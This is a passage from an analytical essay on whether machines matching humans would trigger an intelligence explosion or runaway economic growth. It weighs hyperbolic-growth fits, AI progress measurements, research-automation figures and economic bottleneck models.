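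We can't tell from the events whether he chose well. Moving the zero from 2005 to 2045 changes the age of an event a million years ago by 0.004%, too little to see on the chart. Only the few most recent events could show which date fits better, and Kurzweil's line leaves out the last 30 years.

Kelly also claimed that Benjamin Franklin's chart would have pointed to 1800. That can't be true of a fixed hyperbolic history. Suppose the gap before the next event is always half the time left until 2000. An event in 1790 is 210 years before 2000, so the next one follows after 105 years. The line on Franklin's chart would have levelled off at a gap of about 100 years and would not have shown a singularity.

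But Franklin would have drawn up his own list of events, and people remember recent events best. If someone in any century lists events from one, two, four and eight years ago, and so on, the gap between each event and the next is always half the age of the earlier one. The chart then shows a straight line that points to the present, even if major events have happened at a steady rate. Such a list needs only 21 events to go back a million years, and one made a century later would point to a date a century later. The chart is no evidence for a date without a test for real acceleration, which would require defining a major event in advance or comparing lists that people made in different centuries.

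### Roodman's fit to economic output

The economist David Roodman repeated von Foerster's exercise with gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. He thinks output is a better guide than population to a society's capacity for innovation. His series runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added random shocks to the growth law to allow for events such as the Black Death. Half of the model's simulated futures from 2019 reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never reaches infinity is one in 10⁶⁹.

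Roodman stresses that those odds hold only if the model is right. When he starts the simulation in 10,000 BCE instead, the median year of the explosion is 1527. Some simulated histories explode before 3000 BCE and others still haven't by the year 5000, so chance alone can move the date by thousands of years. He concludes that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and might collapse as well as explode, but he doesn't expect infinite output.

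Recent growth already falls well short of the fitted curve. Roodman's trend line reaches $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which implies an e of about 0.56. By the formula for the time left, the economy in 2019, 28 years before the curve reaches infinity, should have been growing at 1/(0.56 × 28), or 6.4% a year. The real economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. In Roodman's own test, the last four data points, from 1990 on, are also all lower than the model's predictions from earlier history.

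The early data are also weak. The first figure, $1.6 billion, is an estimate of 4 million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 each. Until 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so for nearly all of history the series mainly reflects population estimates. Roodman quotes a standard source for those estimates: "[We] haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The long run of his curve therefore largely repeats von Foerster's pattern rather than independently supporting it.

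*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* finds that C/(T − t)² fits world output from the year 1 to 1973 almost perfectly. That corresponds to an e of 0.5, close to Roodman's value, but the fitted period ends just as population growth was starting to slow. A reader commenting on a repost of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* sees such a slowdown as the natural outcome of the growth these models describe. The economist Michael Kremer found that population growth rose with population for most of the past million years, until incomes were high enough that people stopped responding to economic progress by having more children.

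The best data, from rich countries in modern times, look exponential. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, says that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although growth in world output accelerated over the past 10,000 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, says that the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of 30% or more by 2043, even though growth has not increased since 1880. The author thinks the acceleration could return if more output again led to more people, or to something that does their work. The growth curve alone doesn't show whether either will happen.

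### Hanson's growth modes

Roodman's model also fails to predict the Industrial Revolution. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the paths the model projected from earlier data. The economist Robin Hanson treats such breaks as the main pattern. In his account, the economy grows exponentially for a long time, then quickly switches to a much faster exponential. Foresight Institute reports that the growth rate jumped about 250-fold with farming and about 60-fold with industry.

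Hanson estimates that the industrial mode has now lasted for about as many doublings as farming did, so another jump could come this century. If it is as large as the last two, today's doubling time of about 15 years will fall to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson himself says a week to a month, which is faster than his own factors imply.)

An endless series of growth modes could produce a singularity, though no single mode contains one. If every mode lasts for the same number of doublings and is 60 times faster than the one before, each takes one-sixtieth as long, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. Foresight Institute's essayist finds that implausible and prefers a series in which the speedup shrinks, from 250 times to 60 to 15. The next doubling time would then be one year, and the series would not reach a singularity at any finite date. Only two jumps are on record,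 and the data are rough, so we can't tell from history which series is right, or whether there is a series at all.

A switch between growth modes is easy to mistake for hyperbolic growth. On a logarithmic chart, each mode is a straight line, and the curve bends upwards between a shallow line and a steeper one, as a hyperbola does. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* adds that faster-than-exponential growth is common in financial markets, where it usually turns out to be a bubble. An upward bend in a short series might therefore be continuing acceleration, a one-time change of rate, or a bubble that is about to burst.

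### Looking for a finite date in AI data

Early in 2026, Pedersen's half-joking blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* looked for hyperbolic growth in five measures of AI progress:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge;
- the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a dollar buys;
- the time between major model releases;
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI;
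- the share of code written by GitHub's AI assistant Copilot.

Pedersen fitted k/(T − t) + c to each series and tried a range of end dates T. If a series curves towards a finite date, the fit should be best at that date and get worse on either side. If the series is straight, the fit keeps improving as T moves further away, because a very distant hyperbola is almost a straight line. Only one of the five series, the number of papers about emergence, gave a finite date, in 2034. Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate, while people were "freaking out" at an accelerating rate.

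Several of the null results are weaker evidence than they seem. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so they could never follow a hyperbola for long. The Copilot series had only two points, which any such curve fits perfectly. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so the straight line means exponential growth, not constant yearly gains.

The one positive result is also weak, because Pedersen compared the hyperbola only with a straight line. An exponential also curves upwards, so this method would give it a finite date too. The hyperbola that best matches an exponential's bend at a given point reaches infinity 2/g years later, where g is the exponential's continuous annual growth rate. For a quantity that doubles every year, that is 2.9 years after the middle of the data, and each added year of data would move the date later. Showing that the papers are heading for a singularity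 would require showing that a hyperbola fits them better than an exponential does.

METR's time horizons, the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time, are a better test because they have no built-in ceiling. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Hyperbolic growth would produce shrinking doubling times like these, but so would a single speed-up around 2024, because the periods overlap and the longer ones include more of the slower years before it.

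The simple hyperbola is easy to rule out. Two years at 89 days per doubling is about eight doublings. On a simple hyperbola, each doubling uses up half the remaining time, so after eight doublings only 1/256 of the initial time would be left, or about three days, but models released months later still had finite horizons. A gentler acceleration is harder to exclude, because with an e of 0.1 each doubling is only 7% shorter than the one before.

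Later estimates suggest a steadier pace. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using a stricter standard of 80% success, and in June Anthropic described it as roughly four months. Both are longer than 89 days, but continuing acceleration would have made them shorter. The evidence best fits a one-time drop in the doubling time, from about seven months to about four. However, METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the best models had reached by the spring, so its chart could not show any further acceleration since then.

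Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, provides clearer evidence. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The leading score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The rate changed once and has since been steady, with no sign that the score will grow without limit as it approaches a particular date. The index's units come from Epoch's statistical method, so a straight line in points may correspond to exponential growth in some other measure of ability, but the growth rate would still have changed only once, in 2024.

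## Whether machines that match humans would set off an intelligence explosion

The growth rate jumped in 2024 and could jump again if machines took over the work of improving machines. This is the most common reason for thinking that parity matters. Machines that matched humans at everything could do AI research, and better AI would then mean better AI researchers. Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how much research the machines added and how quickly further improvements became harder to find.

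### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that those machines would design better ones still. Chalmers divides the argument into steps, using three levels of machine intelligence:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

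His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will lead to AI+ soon after, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after. He qualifies all three with "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines, and deliberate prevention. "Soon after" means within decades, although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable.

Chalmers supports the premise that there will be AI by arguing that the brain is a kind of machine, which engineers should eventually be able to emulate. He adds that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to produce it much faster. Anyone asking what would happen once machines match humans can grant this premise.

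The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if engineers can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since having better sex doesn't make the resulting children more intelligent. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. He thinks machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers could improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) doubts even this, writing that progress in learning algorithms had been neither quick nor easy and that the recent successes of AI had come largely from more data and bigger networks.

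The step from AI+ to AI++ is the intelligence explosion. If each generation of AI can design a successor that is more intelligent by at least a fixed percentage, enough generations will reach any level of intelligence. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. With improvements of 10% each time, 49 generations multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. But if the first improvement is 10% and each later one is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

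Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, suggesting that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person determined whether they could design a computer or nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both points are fair, and they leave little evidence that the thesis would hold for dozens of generations.

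### Whether equalling humans is enough

Good's argument assumes a machine that surpasses people, and it doesn't work as it stands for one that only equals them. If people can just manage to build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine can build another of the same intelligence too.

Design ability depends on accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence. Engineers have been improving computers for some 80 years without becoming much more intelligent. A machine equal to them could presumably continue their work and eventually build something better. That alone would only continue progress at the human pace. An intelligence explosion requires faster progress, which might come from running many copies of the machine at high speed.

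Suppose a company employs 1,000 AI researchers and has enough computing power to run 10,000 copies of an AI that is exactly as good as one of them. The copies work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so they supply 42 times as many hours of research as the staff. Many would duplicate each other's work, but even if the pace of progress rises only with the square root of effort, it would be about 6.5 times the human pace. The workforce would be superhuman even though no single copy is. The result depends heavily on cost, because a company that could afford only 100 copies would add less than half the hours its staff already work. It also depends on which humans the AI matches. An AI that equalled an average person, as in Chalmers's lowest level, would not help, since the average person can't do AI research.

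The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made an argument from speed in 1985, and Yudkowsky stated it more briefly in 1996. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI equal to those engineers takes over the work. Each doubling also speeds up the AI engineers, so the next one takes half as long. As in the earlier example, all the doublings fit within four years, even if the engineers never become more intelligent. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky has since marked his essay obsolete.

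Engineers' thinking is only part of the cycle, which weakens this argument. Thorstad points out that better hardware also requires mines, factories and energy, and that speeding up nine-tenths of a process without limit makes the whole process at most ten times faster. If a tenth of each two-year cycle is spent waiting for factories, no doubling can take less than about ten weeks. Computers would still improve much faster than before, but their growth would become ordinary exponential growth and never reach infinity.

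Faster or more numerous minds are also not necessarily more intelligent. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter imagines a society of software minds living in a virtual world. If someone speeds up the minds and their world together, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world appears to slow down. If someone uses the extra computing power to add minds instead, each mind's intelligence stays bounded. Hutter accepts that a larger society can produce more inventions per year, but he sees no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

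Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, objects to treating numbers as a substitute for ability in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He points out that standard growth models imply that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This seems wrong to him. His objection is a good one against relying on copies of an AI that falls short of the best researchers, but it has less force once the AI has matched them. Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog, which Walsh repeats as an objection, also has less force at that point. Speeding up a mind doesn't give it skills it lacks, but a machine that matches humans already has the skills.

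### Whether human level is a special threshold

Walsh argues that human intelligence is just one point, or more precisely a spread of points, on a range that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. He asks whether a machine would have to surpass the average person or the cleverest person ever before runaway growth began. Copernicus and Darwin showed that humans are less special than people had thought, and Walsh sees no reason to suppose that our own level of intelligence is a tipping point, though he allows that there might be one somewhere.

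He also considers the reply that humans are the only creatures able to design new intelligence. He answers that this assumes what it is meant to prove. People may not be intelligent enough to build a machine that could start an explosion, and even a superhuman machine might not be able to start one.

This is a good answer to anyone who claims that reaching human level guarantees an explosion. But human level is still important for a more modest reason, which is that humans currently do the engineering. Any other species' level of ability would matter in the same way if that species built the machines. As long as AI research requires people, the number of people limits its pace, and training a new researcher takes more than twenty years. Once machines can do an engineer's job, computing power becomes the limit instead. Whether this would lead to runaway growth remains open.

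If this reply is right, the threshold that matters is AI researchers' skill at AI research, not general human intelligence. Machines would also cross it gradually, as Walsh suspected, because they may replace junior programmers years before they replace the people who decide what to study.

### Kendiukhov's switch

Kendiukhov builds the replacement of engineers into a simple model. Let A be the level of machine intelligence, I the intelligence of human engineers in the same units, and k a constant. While humans do the engineering, machines improve according to

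dA/dt = k·I·A

Since I is fixed, this is exponential growth at the rate kI. When A reaches I, machines become the engineers and A replaces I in the equation:

dA/dt = k·A²

This is hyperbolic growth. As an illustration, Kendiukhov sets today's machines at 1 and humans at 100. His 18-month doubling time for computing speed gives a growth rate kI of 0.462 a year. Machines would then reach parity with humans after ln(100)/0.462 = 9.97 years, and infinity 1/0.462 = 2.16 years after that.

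The model assumes a sudden switch, in which machines contribute nothing to engineering until the day they match humans, and humans contribute nothing from then on. If both instead contribute throughout, the growth rate is k(I + A), with k unchanged. The table compares the two versions.

| Years from the start | Machine level, with a switch at parity | Machine level, with people and machines working together |
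|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 |
| 8.5 | 51 | 101 |
| 9.5 | 81 | 394 |
| 10 | 101 | infinite |
| 12.1 | infinite | – |

When people and machines work together, the model reaches parity after 8.5 years and infinity after 10. The original model takes about 10 years just to reach parity. Nothing in particular happens at parity, because the growth rate has been rising all along.

Kendiukhov accepts that hyperbolic growth could begin before parity. An AI less intelligent than people in general might still be better at developing AI or producing computers, and teams of people and machines might outperform either alone, as they have in chess. He also concedes that the later growth law cannot be inferred from the present trend, because for any level of human intelligence and any observed growth rate, some value of k makes the exponential stage fit. The only early sign would be growth that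 started to accelerate before parity, and he expects a real transition to be gradual enough for people to see it.

The 2.16-year estimate also depends on the assumption that a machine twice as intelligent improves AI twice as fast. In Kendiukhov's more general version, the growth rate after parity is proportional to A^(n−1), and the time from parity to infinity is 1/((n − 1) × 0.462). If n is 1.1, that time is about 22 years instead of two. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of machine intelligence, that intelligence grows faster than any ordinary exponential but never reaches infinity.

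### Diminishing returns

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. The US Food and Drug Administration approved over 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 even though their research productivity fell 18-fold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would not escape this, because the problems are just as hard no matter who works on them. Even a small decline in productivity, repeated over many rounds of self-improvement, would become very large.

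Moore's law continued despite falling research productivity because the industry put in enough extra people and money to compensate. The number of human researchers can't grow like that forever, but the number of AI researchers might, since each improvement in AI could make them better or cheaper to run. Diminishing returns therefore slow any feedback loop, but it need not die out if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty.

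Felten thinks the difficulty of designing better machines may well prevent an explosion. In a second Princeton CITP post, he points out that since the 1980s, the computing power available to chess programs has grown exponentially and their algorithms have improved at a similar pace, yet their Elo ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years. Elo is the standard measure of chess skill, and a player rated 100 points above another can expect to win 64% of the time. If designing machines is like chess, he argues, exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brings only linear growth in its ability to design better machines, so there would be no explosion. He doesn't claim to know that machine design is like this, but as someone who has studied computational complexity, he finds it very plausible.

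Thorstad cites the same pattern in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and modelling underground oil reserves. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years, a claim few people would accept.

One difficulty with the chess example is that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Whether chess programs improved linearly or exponentially therefore depends on whether one measures Elo or the odds. Chalmers admits that his own argument has the same weakness, since an explosion on one scale of intelligence can disappear on a logarithmic one.

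The choice of scale matters because similar-sounding assumptions lead to very different futures. In the table, A is again the level of machine intelligence.

| Yearly gain in A is proportional to | Growth of A | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| log A | barely faster than a straight line | Felten, if design is like chess |
| A | exponential | Kendiukhov, before parity |
| A × log A | faster than exponential, but always finite | Kendiukhov, as an alternative |
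| A² | hyperbolic, reaching infinity on a date | Kendiukhov, after parity |

Both logarithmic versions assume that extra intelligence helps less and less. In Felten's, a smarter designer adds slightly more units of intelligence per year, while in Kendiukhov's alternative it adds a slightly higher percentage. Deciding which better describes AI research requires data on that research. Chess results can't settle the question because chess programs don't design their successors.

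### When research pays for more research

Economists answer this kind of question by asking whether each round of progress produces enough extra research to pay for the next. Tadepalli applies the idea to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating while the number of researchers and the amount of computing hardware stay fixed. In his model, AI technology at level A grows at the rate

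g = δ × R^λ / A^β

Here R is the total research done by people and machines, and δ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. With staff and hardware fixed, R can rise only if AI gets better. If R is proportional to A^m, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λm − β). Progress accelerates if λm is greater than β, that is, if the return, λm/β, exceeds one.

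The value of m depends on progress in efficiency and in the automated share. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do. The automated share is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. Tadepalli calls this fraction "capability", but it covers only AI research and is much narrower than parity. Research tasks depend on one another, so writing code a thousand times faster helps little if a person still has to check every result.

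The table applies his formula to research capacity, where 1 is the output of the human staff alone. It uses his central estimate of how well some research tasks can make up for others.

| Automated share | AI supplies 10 times the work of the staff | AI supplies 100 times | AI supplies unlimited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 134,000 |

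Along the top row, more AI labour hardly helps, because people still do most of the tasks. In the left-hand column, going from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because there is not enough AI labour to go round. Each kind of progress eventually stalls without the other, so the slower one determines m. An explosion therefore requires two returns to exceed one:

efficiency return = λη/β

automated-share return = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

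When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. The remaining term, σ, measures how easily more output on one task can replace output on another.

Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent history. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at AI companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the continuous growth rates, 0.92 by 0.86, gives an efficiency return of 1.07, just above the threshold. For the automated share, he combines the growth of METR's time horizons since 2023 with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. He attributes 46% of the horizon growth to better software and most of the rest to more computing power, which would not grow in this scenario. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

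Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published estimates. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded one. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much the published estimates differ. Most of the uncertainty comes from efficiency growth, which the estimates he pools put at between 0.09 and 1.17 a year. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

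Even if the central estimate is right, "explosion" is a strong word. With a return of 1.07, a tenfold increase in all the research ever done would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 17%. Growth accelerates much faster in Kendiukhov's model, where each doubling of machine intelligence doubles the growth rate.

The model also leaves out the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments, counting only the computing power that runs them. Tadepalli considers experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, and a shortage of computing power for them could prevent an explosion even if both returns exceeded one. Some forecasters expect AI to drive an explosion by judging better than any human which ideas to pursue, but the model can represent such judgement only as greater efficiency.

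### Parity without an explosion, and an explosion without parity

Machines could match people at everything without setting off an explosion. Walsh expected something like this. In 2016 he predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth, and thought people might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves". Tadepalli's model shows how it could happen. If the efficiency return is 0.8, doubling all past research makes AI researchers only 1.74 times as productive, which isn't enough to pay for the next doubling. With staff and hardware fixed, growth then slows down however many research tasks AI can do. Parity would still bring a large burst of research, but the burst would fade. (Tadepalli cautions that full automation of research would need a different model, because in his some tasks always remain for humans.)

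An explosion could also begin long before parity. AI research doesn't involve rewiring old houses or calming toddlers, so machines could take it over while they were still poor at both. Chalmers notes that the process needs only an ability that helps to create more of the same ability, and he suggests programming as an example. Other abilities would then improve to the extent that they depend on it, which he finds more plausible for science than for happiness. In Tadepalli's model, AI doesn't have to take over all of AI research, as long as the set of tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough.

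In the invented five-task example, machines match programmers in 2027 and electricians in 2068. If automated AI research set off an explosion in the 2030s, machines would probably match electricians sooner, since better AI could help design better robots. Parity would then be a late consequence of the explosion. Until then, under the parity definition, the singularity would not have happened, even though AI was already improving itself at an accelerating rate.

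### How much AI research AI already does

Companies now publish figures on how much AI contributes to its own development, though Tadepalli notes that there is no agreed measure and each developer reports different statistics. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Walsh's observation ten years earlier that improvements to learning algorithms came from human effort is therefore out of date, at least for programming. But code is only one part of research, and the figure doesn't show how much of the thinking behind the code was Claude's.

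*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright, September 2026) describes a broader measure, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. The index covers 378 categories of task in the company's model research and development, each weighted by the staff time spent on it and rated by how far AI has automated it. The share of work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

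These two findings are consistent. By Tadepalli's formula, automating 26% of research tasks would multiply research capacity by at most 2.2, even with unlimited AI labour. That limit is uncertain, ranging from 1.35 to 5.9 over the values of σ he considers. So the lack of a doubling so far is weak evidence against an explosion later, when the share of tasks automated may be much higher.

The index suggests that the automated share is rising more slowly than Tadepalli estimated. From February to August, the work that Claude didn't lead shrank from about 99% to 74% of the total, a rate of roughly 0.6 a year. Tadepalli's estimate from time horizons implies about 2.5 a year. With the slower rate and his other central values, his formula gives an automated-share return of about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion, instead of 3.45. This is a rough calculation from two data points at one company,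 and Claude may be able to lead more work than it does. Outsiders also can't check the index, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only totals, not the list of tasks or their scores.

OpenAI's main claim, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), is that by its own measurements it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security (September 2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A system that needs help that often saves its supervisors time, but running ten thousand copies would require ten thousand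 times as much supervision. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

According to Tadepalli, *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, also distinguishes the tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them, but focuses on directly measuring how strongly one part of the loop responds to another. Tadepalli's method relies on more assumptions about how research tasks fit together but makes better use of historical data.

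Any of these measurements has to separate AI's contribution from that of other growing inputs. OpenAI's staff has increased about 2.3-fold a year, and the industry's computing power has also grown quickly. That growth alone could speed up progress, but the speed-up would end when the hiring and building stopped.

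## Whether machines that match humans would speed up the economy

Even if AI research did keep accelerating, most of the economy is other work, such as nursing, building and transport. Economists who study automation tend to find that output depends on the tasks machines still can't do. This gives them a reason to care about the last task machines learn to do, even though waiting for that task looks like a flaw if the parity definition is used only to choose a date.

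### The last task as a bottleneck

Thorstad's point about computer hardware, that speeding up nine-tenths of a process makes the whole at most ten times faster, also applies to the output of an economy under simple assumptions. Let f be the share of equally important tasks that machines take over, and let a be the number of times more productive they make each one. The people on the remaining tasks carry on as before. Compared with its starting level, output is then

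1/(f/a + (1 − f))

With 90% of tasks automated, output rises 5.3-fold if a is 10 and 9.9-fold if a is 1,000. As a grows without limit, output approaches 1/(1 − f) times its starting level, where f is the share of tasks automated. That limit is 10 times the starting level at 90% automation and 100 times at 99%, and there is no limit only if every task is automated.

Economists call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. Stanford economist Charles Jones gives another example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more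 productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

The strongest argument that parity at everything is a special point compares two schedules of automation. In both, once machines take over a task, their productivity at it becomes unlimited. In the first, machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year. In the second, they take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year.

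| Tasks automated | Output | Yearly growth, one point of all tasks a year | Yearly growth, 2% of remaining tasks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 50% | 2 | 2% | 2% |
| 90% | 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 99% | 100 | 100% | 2% |
| 100% | no limit | infinite | never reached |

On the first schedule, output after t years is 100/(100 − t), the simple hyperbola, whose finite-time singularity falls exactly on the parity date. On the second schedule, output grows exponentially and machines never reach parity.

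History looks more like the second schedule. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people shrank by 1.6% to 1.9% a year in each of the three periods, while income per person grew about 2% a year. The estimates are uncertain because they come from asking ChatGPT to judge how far each task had been automated, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

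The parity definition guarantees only that machines equal people at the last task, which means a = 1, and in the bottleneck argument output doesn't rise at all at that value. The change at parity is that more machines can be built to do the task, whereas the number of people is more or less fixed.

### What the ceiling assumes

The ceiling of 1/(1 − f) depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution in Tadepalli's model, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If one task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, firms use σ% less of it relative to the other. When σ is 0, firms need the tasks in fixed proportions, just as a bicycle maker needs frames and wheels, and even free wheels would not produce more bicycles without more frames. The ceiling holds when σ is 0.5 and workers stay at their old tasks.

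Jones and Tonetti's model implies a ceiling of (1/(1 − f))^(σ/(1 − σ)) if workers stay in tasks that have been automated. The ceiling rises to (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ)) if they spread out over the remaining tasks.

| σ | 90% automated, workers stay | 99% automated, workers stay | 90% automated, workers move | 99% automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 27 | 720 |
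| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 million |

Every ceiling in the table is finite, so the last task still limits output in principle as long as σ is below 1. If σ were 1 or above, unlimited productivity at a single task would make total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti think σ below 1 is the natural case for this reason, and they use 0.3.

The height of the ceiling matters just as much. At 99% automation, it can be anywhere from no gain to a hundred-millionfold gain. A tenfold larger economy would already be transformed, even if a few tasks still kept it from growing forever.

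Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much output would rise if productivity in particular kinds of work became unlimited. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so automating it completely would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. They assume that cognitive work as a whole accounts for half of what workers earn, or a third of the economy. Unlimited productivity in all of that work would raise output by about 19% if σ is 0.3.

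That last figure is small partly because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and were as good at them as the people already there, the labour on those jobs would double, and the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. Accountants can't quickly become electricians, but over a few decades many people would switch, and new workers would train for the jobs that were left.

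A task also has to be essential to be a bottleneck. "Everything humans can do" includes playing the violin, but steelmaking doesn't depend on that. Firms can sometimes redesign a process to avoid a difficult task. If no machine could rewire an old house, for example, builders might replace the house. The economy could therefore lose its last bottleneck some time before machines match humans at everything.

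### Two kinds of growth explosion

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use the weak-link model to work out when automation would produce a singularity. They distinguish two kinds. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite within a finite time. They read Kurzweil as predicting Type I and Vinge as predicting Type II.

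Type I can follow from automating the production of all goods and services. Output is then A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is the output of each unit of it. Machines produce output, and people invest part of that output in more machines, so no shortage of workers slows growth down. The growth rate is

g + sA − δ

where g is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output invested, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose A grows at 2% a year, people invest a fifth of output, 5% of machines wear out, and the machines are worth 2.5 years of output, which makes A 0.4. The economy grows at 5% at first. After 35 years A has doubled and growth is 13%, and after 70 years it is 29%.

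Type II can follow from automating research, even if people still make all the goods. More ideas raise output, higher output funds more machines, and more machines produce more ideas. In the version that Aghion and colleagues analyse, this loop leads to infinite output in finite time if earlier discoveries make later ones easier on balance. It may not do so if discoveries get harder to find, as much of the evidence suggests.

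A Type II explosion doesn't always require complete automation. When σ is exactly 1, it can occur with only half the tasks automated in both production and research, if the returns to new ideas are strong enough. According to a note on Jones's own copy of the chapter, one step of the published proof is wrong, and the economist Philip Trammell provided a correct one. But when σ is below 1, which the three economists consider more realistic, any essential task left to people prevents the explosion.

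Economic growth can stay ordinary even when almost all tasks are automated. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The automated share approaches 100%, output grows steadily, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive. This is an example of Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of sectors that improve slowly to take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper.

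Even complete automation might not be enough. Computing has become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, but thermodynamics limits how efficient a power plant can be. If a superintelligence could raise productivity without limit in only some tasks, the others would still constrain output, because of physics rather than human labour.

### How slow an explosion could be

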